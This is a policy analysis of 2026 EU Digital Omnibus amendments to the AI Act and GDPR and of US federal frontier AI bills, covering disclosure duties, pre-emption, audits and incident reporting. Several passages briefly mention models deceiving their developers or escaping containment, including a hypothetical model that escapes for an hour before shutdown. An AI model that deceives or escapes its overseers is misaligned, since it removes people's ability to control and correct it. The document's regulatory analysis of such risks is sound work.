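A new paragraph in Article 2 could also reduce disclosure. It lets the Commission limit certain requirements for AI in regulated products if other EU laws on those products protect people at least as well. These include Article 13, which requires providers to tell deployers how to interpret a system's output. Parliament had proposed a broader change with a similar aim, but the new paragraph appears only in the column for the draft agreement, so nobody outside the talks could have commented on its wording in advance.

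Deployers will lose nothing if the Commission uses the power only where the other law requires equivalent information. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide through delegated acts, which Parliament and the Council can block but not amend.

The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as one if its failure would not endanger anyone. This removes documentation duties from some systems, but probably from few that make decisions about individuals.

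### The GDPR: automated decisions and access requests

The GDPR amendments are still a proposal. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22, which the CJEU reads as a prohibition on fully automated decisions with serious effects. The current exceptions cover contracts, legal authorisation and consent. The new version would state when companies may make such decisions. EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. This matters because courts usually read exceptions narrowly.

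The change with the clearest practical effect concerned contracts. At present, a company relying on the contract exception must show that the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. A customer refused a phone contract can argue that automating the decision was unnecessary because an employee could have reviewed her application. Under the Commission's text, the decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it.

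This would have weakened the protection against automated decisions, but the Commission left in place the rights to contest a decision and to receive information about the logic involved. If companies had automated more decisions as a result, more people would have been entitled to an explanation.

The proposed change to Article 12(5) was a more direct threat to that right, because a person obtains an explanation by making an access request. Companies can already refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a fee for them. The Commission wanted to let them do the same when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their own data. It also wanted to make it easier for companies to show that a request is excessive. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* lists the provision among the package's "more practical changes".

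A person can misuse requests by filing them only to pressure a company in an unrelated dispute. But people who ask for an explanation usually have another purpose too. A woman refused a loan wants the loan, or evidence of discrimination, and a credit agency could call either one a purpose other than data protection. The agency would be the first to judge her motives, and if it refused her request, she would have to complain or sue to get an answer.

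The change would affect workers as well as borrowers. A European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the package would weaken employees' data protection rights, according to Turki (2026) on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, a purpose beyond data protection.

Two other amendments affected transparency. Companies doing simple, low-risk processing would no longer have had to inform people in some cases, though according to Arendt this exemption did not cover profiling. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission also wanted data to count as personal only for organisations that could identify the person. An organisation that could not identify anyone would not have to give people access to the data or explain how it used them.

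The Data Protection Board and the Supervisor opposed the new definition in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as quoted by White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy group noyb called the Commission's package "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*.

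### The Council's drafts of 2026

The Council of the EU began removing these changes early, and its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council appeared to have dropped the new structure of Article 22 and the new definition of personal data. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi took this as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities, though it saw other dangers in the draft.

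A revised text followed on 21 May (Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026)). It added recitals about an opinion on pseudonymisation that the Data Protection Board should publish, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council presidency explained in a note that the opinion would not bind companies directly but could eventually lead to a binding decision in a particular case (Council of the European Union).

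Critics who wanted more deregulation disliked this approach. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives more power to regulators who already read the GDPR too strictly. Moving a duty into a recital had helped companies in the original GDPR negotiations, but a recital can also help a regulator that wants to interpret the law broadly.

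The governments were due to agree their position in late June, but the presidency took the item off the agenda. Germany and seven other countries, including Italy, Poland and Sweden, had asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* called the result a deadlock, which Ireland inherited when it took over the presidency in July.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data but makes it easier for companies to train AI on such data. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems called this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group also objected that the Commission had used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

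*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Germany objected partly because there had been no prior impact assessment. According to noyb, Germany still supported the clause on AI, so its vote was not necessarily a vote for stronger privacy.

EDRi's finding about Article 22 concerns the February draft, and the Council revised its text several times before October, so the finding is good evidence of where the governments began but not of what they will defend in the trilogue. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates amendments by their effect on privacy, gives the Greens +17 and the Socialists and the Left +12 each. LobbyPlag found a similar tendency on the left in 2013. Until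 Parliament and the Council agree, Articles 12, 15 and 22 remain as they were in 2016, and courts can still enforce the right to an explanation.

### Lobbying and other explanations

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package article by article with the technology industry's lobbying demands and found many similarities. They also calculated that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying had grown from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

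The comparison is good evidence that the Commission proposed changes companies wanted, but it cannot show that the companies were the reason, because others wanted some of the same changes. EU leaders had called for simpler rules before the Commission wrote its proposal, and FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a joint industry appeal, cites their declarations of November 2024 and March 2025. Sweden's prime minister asked to pause the AI Act in June 2025, and France and Germany called for a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules the day before the Commission published its package. Companies may have lobbied these governments too, but the governments also had their own worries about slow growth and dependence on American technology.

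The spending figures are less informative about the Omnibus because they cover everything the digital industry lobbies on in Brussels, including competition law and online content. Companies had also spent much of the money before the Omnibus was proposed. The figures do show that the industry can afford to make its case in every ministry and committee, which few of its critics can.

The outcome so far also differs from what industry asked for. More than 30 associations had signed an appeal for more time, and companies got a long delay to the high-risk duties, which AAVIT, a Czech industry group, welcomed in June. But they did not get rid of registration or the duty to train staff, and the Council's first draft removed several of the GDPR changes they would have found most useful. The Swedish business federation complained that the Council was backing away from simplification (Svenskt Näringsliv's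 *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). Industry groups had an interest in appearing dissatisfied while negotiations continued, but their complaints match the changes in the text.

The economic case for the GDPR cuts is also less specific than it appears. Il Sole 24 Ore cites estimates that the GDPR reduced smaller firms' profits by about 8.5% on average. Even if that figure is right, it covers the whole regulation and doesn't separate out the cost of access requests or explanations, so it cannot show that limiting them would help small firms much.

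Late standards account well for the delay to the AI Act's technical duties, but less well for the proposal to end registration of systems that providers have judged exempt. A provider that has already documented why its system is exempt needs little extra time to enter a summary in a database, and data protection authorities, which had no commercial interest in the outcome, objected to ending registration. The proposal more likely reflects the Commission's wish to reduce paperwork and companies' reluctance to draw attention to these systems.

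## Federal frontier AI bills in the United States in 2026

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so state laws still set the rules. In 2026, members of Congress began drafting federal duties that could add to or replace those laws.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Trahan revised that bill in November, and two rival texts appeared by early December.

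| Text | Main duties | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June | Public safety plans | Barred for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Public safety plans and model reports, audits, confidential incident reports | Barred on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| White House Accord, September | Outside auditors, by voluntary promise | Unaffected |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Outside evaluations, reports of imminent risks | Barred on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
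| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Outside verification | Stronger laws kept |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December | Safety plans, incident reports, government evaluators inside companies | Stronger laws kept |
| MONITOR Act, December | Outside verification, approval before release | Stronger laws kept |

None of these bills is close to passing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed, which will open every clause to change again.

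### Who would have to disclose what

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report with each new model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Large developers are companies that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. They must also publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it, and normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which judges whether the company's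 safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months.

The public would get the safety plans, the model reports and redacted copies of the audits. Incident reports would go in confidence to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could also ask for them. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a report filed 30 days late could cost a company up to $30 million. The government could also order the suspension of a dangerous model. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

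Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build more capable successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls Trahan's bill the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Some consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the federal frontier AI bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. The outline includes safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released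 them. Direct access to the models would make the evaluators much less dependent on what the companies chose to write down.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. Requiring approval gives developers a strong reason to disclose evidence, because those that withhold it may not be allowed to sell their models, but it does not by itself make that evidence public.

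The White House Accord is weaker in law than any of these bills because it is voluntary, and breaking it carries no statutory fine. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed it with President Trump on 29 September, weeks after he had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax". The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), later told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. If the auditors report only to the companies that pay them, outsiders will learn little from their work.

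### Pre-emption as a way to narrow duties

Congress can bar states from legislating on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. If a federal transparency duty replaces a stronger state one, people get less information, even if Congress passes the federal bill without weakening it.

Suppose a company that has trained a frontier model earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI development over three years. California requires the company to publish a safety plan because its revenue is above $500 million, but the July FRONTIER Act does not, because the company's spending is below $1 billion. If the federal act displaced California's requirement, the company could remove the plan from its website.

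The June draft would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts" (quoted by ArcaMax). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption.

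The sponsors responded in July by limiting the bar to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* welcomed the narrower clause, which generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. But those three subjects are also the core of the state laws, and Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The office's summary gives no end date for the bar, whereas the June version would have lapsed after three years.

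The July bill was stronger than the state laws on some points. It required yearly audits, which only Illinois requires among the three states, and it required developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. There is also a reasonable case for a single set of rules, since developers sell the same models in every state.

Pre-emption is most harmful over time because states can no longer respond to new events. In November 2026, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. The July bill would probably have blocked the monitors. Its federal requirements for safety plans and audits would have started a year after enactment, so if its bar on state rules had applied immediately, developers might have had no such duties under state or federal law for that year.

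All three current bills let states go further. Whether this lasts depends on whose votes the sponsors need. Obernolte, who co-led the version with pre-emption, has not formally joined the version without it, although Trahan is still talking to him. But Maloy, a Republican, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The sponsors may have to accept pre-emption to get a deal, but evidently not every Republican insists on it.

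### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Lobbyists usually ask for changes to a legislator's text, but Anthropic, which the law would regulate, had written a complete bill of its own three months after the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act.

Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from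 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The draft also barred state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators needed no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Because state laws were barred and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

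Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required the court to consider the harm a blocking order would cause, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model, because it stopped states from restricting such models.

The objection about licences is convincing, but the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance auditors do not need a licence either, and developers pay them too. The act does require them to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer. Only the verifiers who assess the largest companies need a licence, and they judge whether safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's draft gave that harder job to evaluators with no required qualifications.

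An Anthropic spokesperson briefly defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim suspected that Anthropic, which had been in conflict with the Trump administration, mainly wanted protection from arbitrary government orders. That would be a legitimate reason to want a court involved, but it would not explain why the draft prevented the department from setting standards for evaluators.

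Hashim acknowledged that the draft dealt better than the FRONTIER Act with companies' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research. Within three days of the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

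### Clauses that earlier laws narrowed

Penalties look the most likely to be weakened. California and New York both cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, with little public explanation. The July FRONTIER Act also sets a maximum of $1 million, but it counts each day of a violation separately, so the total can be much higher. Without that provision, a company would pay at most $1 million for a late report, however late it was. That is very little for a company with billions in revenue, and few people outside Congress would notice if the provision were removed.

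The definition of an incident would be just as easy to change, but the change would be harder to defend. The July text covers stolen weights, loss of control and deception by a model, whether or not harm results. Legislators could narrow it as California did in September 2025 by adding a few words requiring death or injury. However, California's law did not cover the OpenAI hacks of July 2026, and OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law. A sponsor who proposed the same cut now would have to explain why such an event should go unreported.

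More dangerously, the bill does not define "loss of control". A company could argue that it never lost control of a model that escaped for an hour before engineers shut it down.

Requirements for outside audits are less likely to be cut now than in 2025, when California dropped them. Illinois has enacted them, and the White House Accord and even Anthropic's draft include some kind of outside check. The dispute is now over auditors' independence and powers. A law could require audits but let companies choose undemanding auditors, so the rules for licensing auditors deserve more attention than the audit requirement itself.

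The requirement to publish safety plans will probably survive too, since large developers already have to publish them in California, but the rules on what the plans must contain are more likely to be weakened. The July bill lists nine subjects, but a plan only has to include "information relating to how" the developer deals with each one. This is close to California's requirement that developers describe how they "approach" risks. The under secretary must set minimum requirements by regulation, which could make the plans much more useful or leave them vague. A similar regulation removed much of the coverage of New York City's hiring law.

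The July text on model reports also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It requires developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, but then refers to "the summaries described in this subsection". A company could cite that phrase to justify publishing only summaries, which is all California requires.

The duty to give regulators information looks the least vulnerable to weakening, though legislators can still cut it, as Colorado did when it repealed reports to its attorney general. Under the July bill, licensed verifiers send their reports to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit them first. Access is weakest for the compliance audit, because the under secretary receives an unredacted copy but the clause on the attorney general's access provides only for a redacted one.

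The July bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them, so coverage could shrink without any vote. She could always be asked to exempt more companies, but if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, she could not bring those models within the law.

### Telling the regulator but not the public

Some information would be dangerous to publish. A full report on how a model helped testers design a biological weapon could help someone build one, and a description of how a thief copied a model's weights could help others do the same.

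A case from December 2026 shows that security concerns about disclosure can be legitimate. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and told the government. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to them. Banks and software companies need time to replace a weak method, and publishing the details before then could give attackers a head start.

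But people outside the government and the two companies cannot check whether the threat is remote. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure and pointed out that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others can find the same weaknesses, secrecy gives only temporary protection, and outsiders need to know whether anyone is using that time well.

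The July FRONTIER Act could make it hard for outsiders to check how well the government supervises AI companies. The under secretary's annual report on incidents would go to Congress and the president with companies' names removed. The verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, although companies would have to publish redacted versions. If a developer reported a serious escape and the under secretary did nothing, a journalist might never find out. In New York City, by contrast, the state comptroller could show that the city's agency had missed violations of the hiring law because he could check employers' public notices.

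Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency publicly urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after the companies' disclosures. People could therefore learn that there was a problem without learning how to exploit it. An incident law could likewise require a prompt public notice with the company's name, the date and the type of incident, while the technical details went only to the regulator.

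The July bill already lets a developer that supplies a model confidentially for national security reasons delay the public report until it releases the model more widely, but the developer must give the report to the under secretary immediately. State attorneys general who receive incident reports would also provide some check on the under secretary, since they answer to different voters.

### Drafting safeguards and their record

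Listing minimum contents in the law itself has helped when the items were specific. New York City's rule specified exactly which figures employers had to publish, while the AI Act's vague duty to summarise training data left the Commission room to exempt small datasets. Legislators can still delete items from such a list, but each deletion is easy to see. The July FRONTIER Act's list of nine subjects would be more useful if the bill specified what a developer had to state about each one, such as the test result at which the developer would refuse to release a model.

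A regulator's power to demand documents has generally survived into final rules. The EU's negotiators kept it when they dropped the public register of general-purpose models, and China's regulators kept a version of it in their final measures. The EU's AI Office used the power within weeks. It achieves little, though, if a regulator doesn't use it or can't understand the answers.

California kept the duty to justify redactions despite objections from industry groups. The July FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring developers to give the under secretary an unredacted copy. It also allows redactions in the verifiers' reports only where "reasonably necessary" and lets federal and state attorneys general ask her to review the redactions. These limits do not apply to safety plans or model reports, which companies can redact more freely. Extending the limits to those documents would be an easy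 improvement. Courts applying the GDPR already review disputed trade secrets instead of accepting a company's word.

A fixed start date gives more protection than a condition somebody has to meet, even though neither Colorado's AI Act nor the EU's high-risk duties started on the date first set. Under the July bill, assessments of the largest developers would begin a year after the under secretary licensed the first verifier with capacity for the work. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but not for the first licence, so a slow or unwilling official could postpone the assessments indefinitely. Adding a latest possible start date, as the European Commission did in its proposal to delay the AI Act, would fix this. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow for AI. The delay would also give opponents time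 to seek a repeal.

Publishing drafts has done more to reverse cuts than to prevent them. After critics read the June House draft, its sponsors narrowed the pre-emption clause within seven weeks. Anthropic promised to revise its own draft only after Politico printed it. New York's legislators won back several duties after the press reported the governor's proposal, although the sponsors' bargaining probably mattered more than the publicity. The British government removed the duty to disclose training data even though it had to do so in public. Publicity is most useful while supporters of the stronger text still have votes to withhold.
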